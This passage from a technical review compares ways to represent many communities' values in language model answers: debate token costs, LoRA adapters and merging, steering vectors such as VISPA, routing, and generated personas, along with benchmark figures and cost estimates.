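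The middle term contains *N*², so doubling the number of agents quadruples the reading of replies. The growth is slower if each agent reads only its own last reply and two others:

| Agents | Tokens when each reads all replies | Tokens when each reads three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| 6 | 19,800 | 12,600 |
| 12 | 68,400 | 25,200 |

These figures assume that agents see only the latest round. If they keep the whole transcript, the number of tokens they read also grows with roughly the square of the number of rounds. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) measured 59,500 tokens for three agents debating school mathematics over five rounds, and cut token use by more than 90 per cent by compressing the history into visual form.

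Adding many agents to a debate can require much more reading for little gain in accuracy. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), 30 debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B were only 2.3 percentage points more accurate than one copy on hard academic questions. The paper also divides the tokens read by the number of independent agents the team was effectively worth. Debate used about 91,000 tokens per effective agent, compared with 7,500 when agents only reviewed their own answers.

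Debate increases running time less than it increases token use. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, debates that used 3.4 times as many tokens as separate answers took only 1.6 times as long, because the models wrote almost the same number of tokens (1.06 times as many). However, with three models that reasoned at length before answering, the third-round prompts reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens and nearly filled the available space.

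### Fewer links, smaller groups, fewer rounds

*Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested the first of these savings with six agents. When each agent read two neighbours instead of all the others, GPT-3.5 read 41.5 per cent fewer tokens on algebra problems and 43.6 per cent fewer on school mathematics, with no loss of accuracy. On a task closer to judging values, predicting which of two answers people had found more helpful, the saving was 50 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 53.5 per cent for Mistral 7B, and accuracy rose slightly.

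These percentages count only the tokens the agents read. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) found that removing links alone saved little money, because providers charge more for written tokens than for read ones. It therefore also limited the length of replies in the early rounds. In the six-agent example, reading three replies instead of six cuts the total number of tokens by 36 per cent, but the bill falls by only 21 per cent if a written token costs five times as much as a read one.

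*GroupDebate* (2024) divides the agents into small groups. Each group debates internally for a few rounds, then passes a summary to the others. With more groups, each agent reads less from its own group but more summaries from others, so an intermediate number of groups uses the fewest tokens. With GPT-3.5, the method used up to 51.7 per cent fewer tokens than ordinary debate, and accuracy improved. In a community ensemble, though, each summary can leave out a minority's argument.

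Optimizing the links between models may not be worth the effort. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had each of eight copies of GPT-4o mini read the output of two randomly chosen peers per round. After 14 rounds, their average accuracy on five benchmarks was 76.9 per cent, compared with 76.3 per cent for a method that learned which links to keep. Random links would also suit a community ensemble, because each model would read different peers over the course of the discussion.

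Stopping early saved many more tokens. Ending the random-peer debates at round 3 instead of round 14 cut the average from about 57,000 tokens per question to 12,000, with accuracy at 77.3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna also did at least as well with three rounds on all three tasks tested, but GPT-4.1 fell from 96 to 91 per cent on school mathematics. Fourteen rounds is unusually long for a debate, and a designer who already planned on three would save nothing.

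Rules for when to stop a debate have less predictable effects on cost. The rule in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) cut the number of model calls by a factor of 3.7 on school mathematics, but raised costs by a factor of 2.1 on academic questions, where debates often ran to the maximum length. *HCP-MAD* (2026) uses only two debaters, after finding that more added cost without much benefit. It treats the debate as deadlocked if both keep their answers while still disagreeing. That rule could work well for contested questions, since the ensemble should report stable disagreement, but two debaters can't represent six communities.

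Some filters increase token use. Tian and colleagues have each agent judge every earlier reply and then read the ones it accepts. In the six-agent example, that could raise the total from 19,800 tokens to as many as 34,200.

Except in the helpfulness test, the studies measured these savings on questions with right answers. None of them checked whether a cheaper discussion kept as many viewpoints.

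### Compared with a prompt or a trained model

The table compares the options on one scale, and all of them use the same 70-billion-parameter main model. In options that include a debate, the main model reads the six final replies and writes the answer.

| Set-up | Operations (× 10¹⁴) | Relative to main model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 0.70 | 1 |
| Main model with a 20-token diversity prompt and a 600-token answer | 1.01 | 1.4 |
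| Six community models, no debate | 2.63 | 3.8 |
| Six community models, three rounds, each reading three replies | 4.14 | 5.9 |
| Six community models, three rounds, each reading all replies | 5.15 | 7.4 |
| Six stance agents run on the main model, three rounds, each reading all replies | 30.1 | 43 |

The cost in the last row is so high because a 70-billion-parameter model processes all the input. Stance agents avoid the cost of training, but if they run on a large model, a debate among them costs far more than one among small community models.

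The diversity prompt is the baseline to beat, since it takes little more computation than a plain answer and covered more values than the ensemble on health questions. A fair test could also give the prompted model as much computation as the ensemble. For six community models without debate, that would be enough to write about 1,760 tokens. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) cites evidence that one long chain of reasoning often matches or beats a multi-agent system that uses the same number of tokens, although this evidence comes from reasoning tasks. For a single user, however, the long answer would take about 50 seconds to write, compared with 15 for the ensemble.

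Training one model to cover more views moves most of the computation to the start. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on eight H100s, with 16,000 examples in the first stage and 12,000 in the second. Suppose a designer did the same with the 70-billion-parameter model, using answers of 1,000 tokens and eight attempts at each question in the second stage. Generating the attempts, comparing them with the original model and training on them would take about 10 operations per parameter per token. Both stages together would take roughly 7.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

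The ensemble spends an extra 1.93 × 10¹⁴ operations on every answer, which would add up to the same amount after about 380,000 answers. A service that answers 10,000 questions a day would reach that total in 38 days. The estimate ignores any difference in answer length. The attempts would also take more chip time than one would expect from the operation count, because generating text is slow.

For a small service, or one whose communities change often, the ensemble could take less computation than the single model. Retraining the single model would take about 18 times as much computation as retraining one community model on 100 million tokens. A designer who can only send text to a company's model can't retrain it this way, but can still give it community models' comments.

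## Replacing community models with adapters, steering vectors, routing or personas

A designer can build an ensemble without storing six separate models or having every model answer every question. The options are to represent each community as a small addition to one shared model, steer a single model toward different values as it writes, consult only one member per question, or replace the members with prompted personas. Each option saves memory, computation or training, but some also remove the link between a view and the people who hold it.

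### Adapters on one shared model

*Modular Pluralism* trained its community models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a base model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights belong to large grids of numbers called matrices. If *W* is one of these matrices and *x* is its input, the adapted model computes

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

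Matrix *A* reduces the input to *r* numbers, where *r* is the adapter's rank, and matrix *B* expands them back to full size. The factor *α* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains all 16.8 million of its weights. With a rank of 16, *A* and *B* have 65,536 weights each, so LoRA trains 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many. However, the adapter can then use only 16 features of the input at that matrix.

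All six default members of *Modular Pluralism* started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so they can share one copy of it in memory. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 7,051 public adapters for seven popular base models. The median rank was 16, and the median file for an 8-billion-parameter base was 160 mebibytes, which would be about half that size at the usual 2 bytes per weight. Six such adapters and a 7-billion-parameter base would need about 14.5 gigabytes, compared with 84 for six full models. In the earlier cost example, the members and the 70-billion-parameter main model would just fit on two H100 chips instead of four. That would leave about 5 gigabytes for the text being processed, so a busy service would probably need a third chip.

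An operator can run an adapter in two ways. The first is to add *BA* into *W* in advance, which adds no computation per token, but that copy of the base can then serve only one community. The second is to keep *W* shared and calculate *BAx* separately, which adds about 1 per cent to the arithmetic for each adapted matrix. One chip can then write all six comments in parallel, fetching the base's weights once for every six tokens. At the speeds assumed earlier, the comments would take about 1.2 seconds instead of 3.4, before any overhead from handling the adapters.

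Six adapters are few by current standards. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems for running many adapters at once. Among the 47 with a reported figure, the median main experiment used 20 adapters, and ten systems had at least one reported run with 1,000 or more. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, can load and remove adapters while the service is running, so a designer can replace one community's adapter without interrupting the others.

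However, reported speeds are a poor guide to choosing a system. Twenty-seven papers compared their system with "vLLM", but Kliukovkin found that they used the name for at least five different set-ups. The reported gains ranged from a few per cent to a factor of 57.9.

Memory therefore no longer tightly limits the number of communities. Separate adapters for all 6,919 forums in *CommunityBench* would take about 580 gigabytes. This is far too much for one chip, but *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes servers that keep adapters in ordinary memory and load them when they are needed for a request. The main model still couldn't read 6,919 comments, so a system that large would need a way to choose which adapters to use.

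Saving memory is harder when the members hold a discussion. When a model reads a text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the text again. Each adapter changes these results, so six members reading the same transcript need six caches. For Llama 3 8B, a 32,000-token transcript takes about 4 gigabytes per member, or 25 gigabytes for six, which is more than the base model takes. A short debate would need far less.

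*ForkKV* (2026) and *LRAgent* (2026) reduce this by storing one shared cache from the base model and a small separate part for each adapter. The sharing is approximate, because adapters in the early layers change what the later layers receive. Sharing most of the cache could also make members slightly more alike, so a designer who wants an ensemble to preserve differences should first compare the members' answers with and without sharing.

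### Merging the adapters

A designer could go further and combine all the adapters into one, which would leave a single model to run. The simplest method takes a weighted average of the changes that the adapters make:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B_iA_i$$

The order of the steps matters. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) points out that averaging the *A*s and *B*s first gives a different result. With two equally weighted adapters, it produces

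$$\tfrac14 B_1A_1 + \tfrac14 B_2A_2 + \tfrac14\big(B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\big)$$

The terms in brackets combine half of one community's adapter with half of the other's. Neither community's text taught the model those changes.

Even a correct merge can damage what the adapters learned. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), merging four Llama 3.1 8B adapters one after another cut accuracy on school mathematics from 70.7 to 60.3 per cent, while more careful merging rules kept it close to the original level. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) reports an average loss of 20.2 points from merging standard adapters and 5.4 points from merging adapters trained to interfere less. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), answers got steadily worse as the number of merged adapters rose from one to five, even though every adapter held information needed for the question.

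These experiments merged skills and knowledge, which don't contradict one another, but no published study appears to have merged adapters from communities with opposing views. The closest evidence is discouraging, because a single GPT-2 that Jiang and colleagues trained on both parties' tweets did far worse than their separate models for each party.

The better merging rules could also be unfair to minorities. One of them, TIES, finds the direction in which the adapters change each weight most overall and discards changes in the other direction. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but if five communities' adapters each raise a weight and a sixth community's adapter lowers it by the same amount, TIES discards the sixth community's change.

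A merged model also has only one default answer, which brings back the averaged view that the ensemble was meant to replace. Merging seems better suited to combining adapters from the same community, such as one trained on its news and one trained on its forum posts.

### Steering one model toward different values

A steering vector changes a model's output without changing its weights. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as tradition, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes.

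Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, used this method to replace the community models. Their system has a pool of 31 values. Ten come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, six from research on cultural differences, and seven from moral theories. The rest are four concepts from AI safety and four moral ideas that Western research tends to neglect, such as karma and honour. The system works as follows:

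1. **Finding the directions.** For each value, a language model writes pairs of texts about the same situation, one expressing the value and one avoiding or opposing it. The researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart from a model's activations. The probe's weights give the direction.
2. **Selecting values.** When a question arrives, an entailment model scores how relevant each of the 31 values is, and the system keeps the top six.
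3. **Steering.** An open model, usually Llama 3 8B, writes six separate comments, each steered toward one value.
4. **Combining.** A main model summarises the comments, picks one, or averages the resulting answer distributions, as in *Modular Pluralism*.

The system adds only as much of a direction as the probe requires. If *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and offset, the steered activations are

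$$\hat h = h + \varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad \sigma\big(w^{\top}\hat h + b\big) \ge P_0$$

The function *σ* turns the probe's score into a probability, and the system chooses the smallest *ε* that raises this probability to the threshold *P₀*. A text that already passes the threshold needs no steering. For example, a score of −1 means a 27 per cent probability that the text expresses the value. To meet a threshold of 90 per cent, the score has to reach 2.2. If *w* has length 2, then *ε* is (2.2 + 1)/2 = 1.6.

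The comments need to stay separate because adding several conflicting directions to one text makes the writing unstable and weakens each value. The steered model has to be open because the system changes its activations, but the main model can be closed, like ChatGPT.

### VISPA's results

The table shows the percentage of listed values covered on VITAL's health questions. It also includes the persona system EthosAgents, described below, and the one-sentence diversity prompt that Shetty and colleagues tested.

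| Main model | Alone | Diversity prompt | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

VISPA scored higher on coverage than the community ensemble with every main model. With Llama 2 7B, VISPA scored 35.9 and the ensemble 15.4. VISPA also scored 2 to 13 points higher than the diversity prompt with every main model, though Zheng and colleagues didn't make that comparison. In a separate test, two annotators compared VISPA's answers with the ensemble's on 100 of the questions. They preferred VISPA's in 65 per cent of cases and the ensemble's in 34 per cent.

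On the original datasets from *Modular Pluralism*, with Llama 2 13B as the main model, VISPA covered 30.3 per cent of the values and the ensemble covered 22.2 per cent. But the ensemble's figure comes from a re-run, and *Modular Pluralism* reports 29.4 per cent with the same main model, which makes VISPA's lead less convincing. The comparison of how well each method matches human answer distributions has the same problem. VISPA's Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.25 and the re-run ensemble's was 0.56, but *Modular Pluralism* reports 0.24 and 0.29 on its two distributional tests. The re-run used only part of the data from those tests, which may explain some of the difference.

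Choosing relevant values improved coverage only slightly on average. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the six selected values with six random ones, average coverage across the six main models in this test fell from 36.7 to 34.7 per cent. It fell from 35.9 to 34.0 with Llama 2 7B and from 35.3 to 30.3 with Llama 2 13B, but rose slightly with Qwen2.5 7B. Selection helped more with matching answer distributions, where it cut the average distance from 0.27 to 0.23.

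The selector also rarely picks some values. Ubuntu, a southern African ethic which holds that people are who they are through others, was among the top six for only 0.7 per cent of the Overton questions, or about 12 of the 1,649. "Face", a person's standing in the eyes of others, was picked about as often. The most frequently selected value, at 66 per cent, was "harmfulness", which no community would call one of its values. A long list of values therefore doesn't guarantee that users will see a wide range of them.

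One printed example concerns destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer. The reference list includes property rights and environmental protection, but the selector chose benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. None of these directly addresses the rig owner's rights or harm to the sea, so those concerns would appear only if a comment raised them.

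### Does steering change the chosen value?

Random values may have done so well because a comment steered toward one value also discusses others. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) tested for this spillover in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They steered Llama 3.2 3B's answers to 200 questions about climate change toward one of four values at a time: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. Another model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one.

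Their measure is the *net steering effect*:

$$\text{net steering effect} = \text{target effect} - \text{spillover}$$

The target effect is the percentage of comparisons in which the steered answer emphasised the chosen value more than the unsteered answer did. Spillover is the average of the same percentage across the other values. If steering toward social justice raises the emphasis on every value equally, the net effect is zero.

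The best uncorrected method scored only 5.9 points, and the others scored 1.5 to 5.8. Pan and colleagues conclude that existing methods make an answer put more emphasis on values in general instead of on the chosen one. But their averages suggest that steering barely changed the emphasis on either the chosen value or the others. The uncorrected answers put more emphasis on the chosen value in 51 to 56 per cent of comparisons, and on the other values in 48 to 50 per cent, which is no more than chance.

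Individual answers do show spillover. In one case, researchers steered toward accuracy on a question about how to get a landlord to install better insulation, but the answer discussed cost savings and property value instead. After the correction described below, the advice was for the tenant to inspect the attic, walls and floors and measure how well they were insulated.

The correction deals with overlap between the directions. For the most common types of steering vector, the overlap between two values' directions was 0.70 to 0.85, where 1 means that they are identical. Adding one unit of the first direction therefore also adds at least 0.7 units of the second. Pan and colleagues put all the overlaps in a table *G*, called a Gram matrix, and use its inverse to choose how much of each direction to add:

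$$\hat h = h + \sum_k a_k d_k, \qquad a = G^{-1}w$$

*w* lists the amount of each value the user wants, *d_k* is the direction for value *k*, and *a_k* is the amount of that direction the system adds. Suppose two directions overlap by 0.7 and the user wants one unit of the first value and none of the second. Using the formula, the system adds 1.96 units of the first direction and subtracts 1.37 of the second. The total along the first direction is 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1.00, and the total along the second is 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0.

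This correction raised the best net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 points. Most of the gain came from the other values, as emphasis on them fell from 49.4 to 42.9 per cent, while the target effect rose only from 55.2 to 56.8. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best corrected method reached 6.0 points. A plain instruction to emphasise the value scored 16.9 on the smaller model, slightly better than corrected steering, although the difference could be due to chance. Combining the instruction with the steering scored 27.7.

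Pan and colleagues didn't test VISPA, and their correction may not help it much, because VISPA takes its directions from probes and the probe directions in their experiment overlapped very little. Those directions still had a net effect of only 5.8 points. VISPA could do better because it adjusts the strength for each text and trains its probes on different material. Zheng and colleagues found that random directions, as opposed to random values, performed much worse, so VISPA's directions have some useful effect.

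A simple, direct check would be to have a judge read the six comments without labels and identify which value each one emphasises. If the judge couldn't match the comments to their values, VISPA's higher coverage would have to come from something other than six distinct viewpoints, such as having more text to summarise.

### Routing each question to one member

Routing sends a question to one member instead of all of them. *Modular Pluralism* tested a version in which the main model chooses a member based on its short description. In the earlier compute example, consulting one member instead of six would cut the computation from 3.8 to about 1.5 times that of the main model alone, not counting the computation needed to choose the member.

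In the earlier steerable test with three possible answers, ChatGPT did worse with routing than with no community models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with aligned main models in a simpler version of the test, where a value either supports or opposes an action.

| Method | Llama 2 13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 34.3 | 84.0 |
| Main model with a prompt | 39.9 | 85.1 |
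| Routed to one member | 54.7 | 69.0 |
| Full ensemble | 71.2 | 85.5 |

Routing improved the score of Llama 2 13B, which did worse than a coin toss by itself, but lowered ChatGPT's by 15 points. ChatGPT probably gave too much weight to a comment from a much smaller model. The full ensemble also gained only 0.4 points over a prompt with ChatGPT, so there was little room for any kind of member to help. Routing again did worse than ChatGPT alone at predicting the most common survey answer in a group of Americans, at 46.0 against 53.1 per cent.

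Recent methods can choose among adapters without training a router. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) matches a question to known tasks and then to the adapters that suit them. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) chooses a set of adapters for each input and merges them, giving the most relevant ones more weight. This is useful for a growing collection because a trained router usually needs retraining or updating whenever someone adds an adapter, as *LoRAWeaver* (2026) explains.

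These methods assume that some adapters are better suited to a question than others. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem, but a question about vaccine mandates doesn't belong to any one community. A router could always send it to the centrist news model because that model's description sounds most relevant, and users would never learn that the religious forum's model disagreed.

Routing also can't provide an Overton answer, because even a perfect router supplies only one community's comment, and any other view has to come from the main model. On the health questions, routing covered slightly more values than the full ensemble with each of the seven main models in the earlier table. But it covered fewer than the main model alone in five of those seven cases, so its lead over the ensemble is better explained by what the ensemble loses when merging comments than by the strength of routing.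 On the original datasets, with Llama 3 8B as the main model, the full ensemble covered 38.8 per cent and routing 25.9 per cent.

A service could produce the right distribution of answers by routing queries to community models at random, in proportion to each community's share of the population. But each user would still see only one view.

Routing works best for steerable requests, where the user wants one viewpoint. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more precise selection method. A language model, given five similar examples, scores each of a set of finished answers from 0 to 1 on several attributes, such as care and authority. The system then picks the answer whose scores are closest to the user's profile.

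Suppose a user wants 1.0 for care and 0 for authority. An answer that scores 0.8 and 0.3 is √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36 away from that target, while one that scores 0.9 and 0.9 is about 0.91 away, so the system picks the first. An ensemble could score its members' comments this way instead of asking the main model which one "best reflects" an attribute. It could also decline to answer if even the closest comment was too far from the target.

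### Personas written for each question

EthosAgents, presented in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, needs neither community text nor access to a model's activations. For each situation, DeepSeek-R1 generates six contrasting personas, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion, and a role such as patient or policymaker. Qwen2.5 7B then writes a comment of about 180 words as each persona, and the main model combines the comments.

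On a question about refusing a COVID-19 vaccine for purely political reasons, the personas argued from utilitarian, libertarian and communitarian positions, among others. The community ensemble answered that people have a right to make personal decisions but should consider the consequences.

The results depend heavily on the main model. EthosAgents had the highest coverage in the earlier table with both Qwen models, at 44.3 and 42.7 per cent. But it covered less than the main model alone with Gemma 7B (30.2 against 38.6) and ChatGPT (21.1 against 26.7). It also did worse than the diversity prompt with four of the seven models. The paper doesn't include that prompt in its comparison.

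The score for Qwen2.5 14B is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 25.5 per cent for what appears to be the same set-up. That would be below the 31.3 per cent that the model scores alone.

With Qwen2.5 7B as the main model, a single persona raised coverage from 32.4 to 38.0 per cent, three raised it to 43.7, and six to 44.3. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from the first persona, before there was any contrast between viewpoints. One reason may be that the instructions required each persona to mention two or three moral values and specific rights or duties, and the reference lists consist of values, rights and duties. Giving the main model the same instruction without a persona would show how much this contributed.

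The details of a persona matter, however. Six personas with only a name, a core value and a right or duty covered 36.4 per cent, compared with 44.3 per cent for more detailed ones. Using a stronger model to write the comments did not always help. Replacing Qwen2.5 7B with DeepSeek-V3 as the comment writer raised ChatGPT's accuracy on steerable opinion questions from 49.9 to 74.0 per cent, but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's coverage from 44.3 to 37.6 per cent.

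The paper also examines a case that went badly, in which the question was about refusing to share junk food with a morbidly obese person. At least three of the personas made much the same argument about health, and others had roles that the researchers considered too abstract, such as "Food Owner" and "Bystander". A model that has to produce six viewpoints for every question will sometimes make distinctions that don't matter to anyone, and a reader will see six personas even if they hold only three different positions.

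### What the substitutes lose

| Option | What the designer builds | Can it give a range of views? | Where the views come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate community models | A fine-tuned model for each community | Yes | Each community's text |
| Separate adapters | An adapter for each community and one shared base | Yes | Each community's text |
| Merged adapters | One combined adapter | Not by default | A blend of the communities' text |
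| Steering vectors | A direction for each value in an open model | Yes, if steering works | Text pairs written by a language model |
| Routing | A way to choose among existing members | No | The chosen community's text |
| Personas | Prompts | Yes | A general model's idea of each persona |

Unlike steering vectors and personas, separate adapters keep all the benefits of community models, because they learn from the same text. VISPA's steering vector for karma, for example, comes from examples that a language model wrote to express or oppose karma. If that model misunderstands how Hindus or Buddhists use the idea, the vector will contain the same mistake, and better steering will make the mistake clearer in the output instead of correcting it.

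An abstract value also leaves out how people apply it. Two religious communities may both value spirituality but disagree about vaccination, because one sees the vaccine as interference with God's will and the other as a way to protect a neighbour. A comment steered toward spirituality could give either reason, or one that neither community has used. A designer who uses an adapter can search the community's training text for the reason, compare the model's answers with a survey, and show its comments to community members, but an invented "Food Owner" has no members to ask.

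Most builders of community models have not run these checks, so their models may also give reasons that their communities would reject. Someone could find out by running the checks on these models, though, which isn't possible with the replacements.

Personas can regain part of that link if they are based on real people. *Plurals* bases some of its personas on survey respondents, and a designer could also put a sample of a community's posts in the prompt. But the tweet comparison by Chu and colleagues suggests that prompting with posts may not capture a community as well as training on them does.
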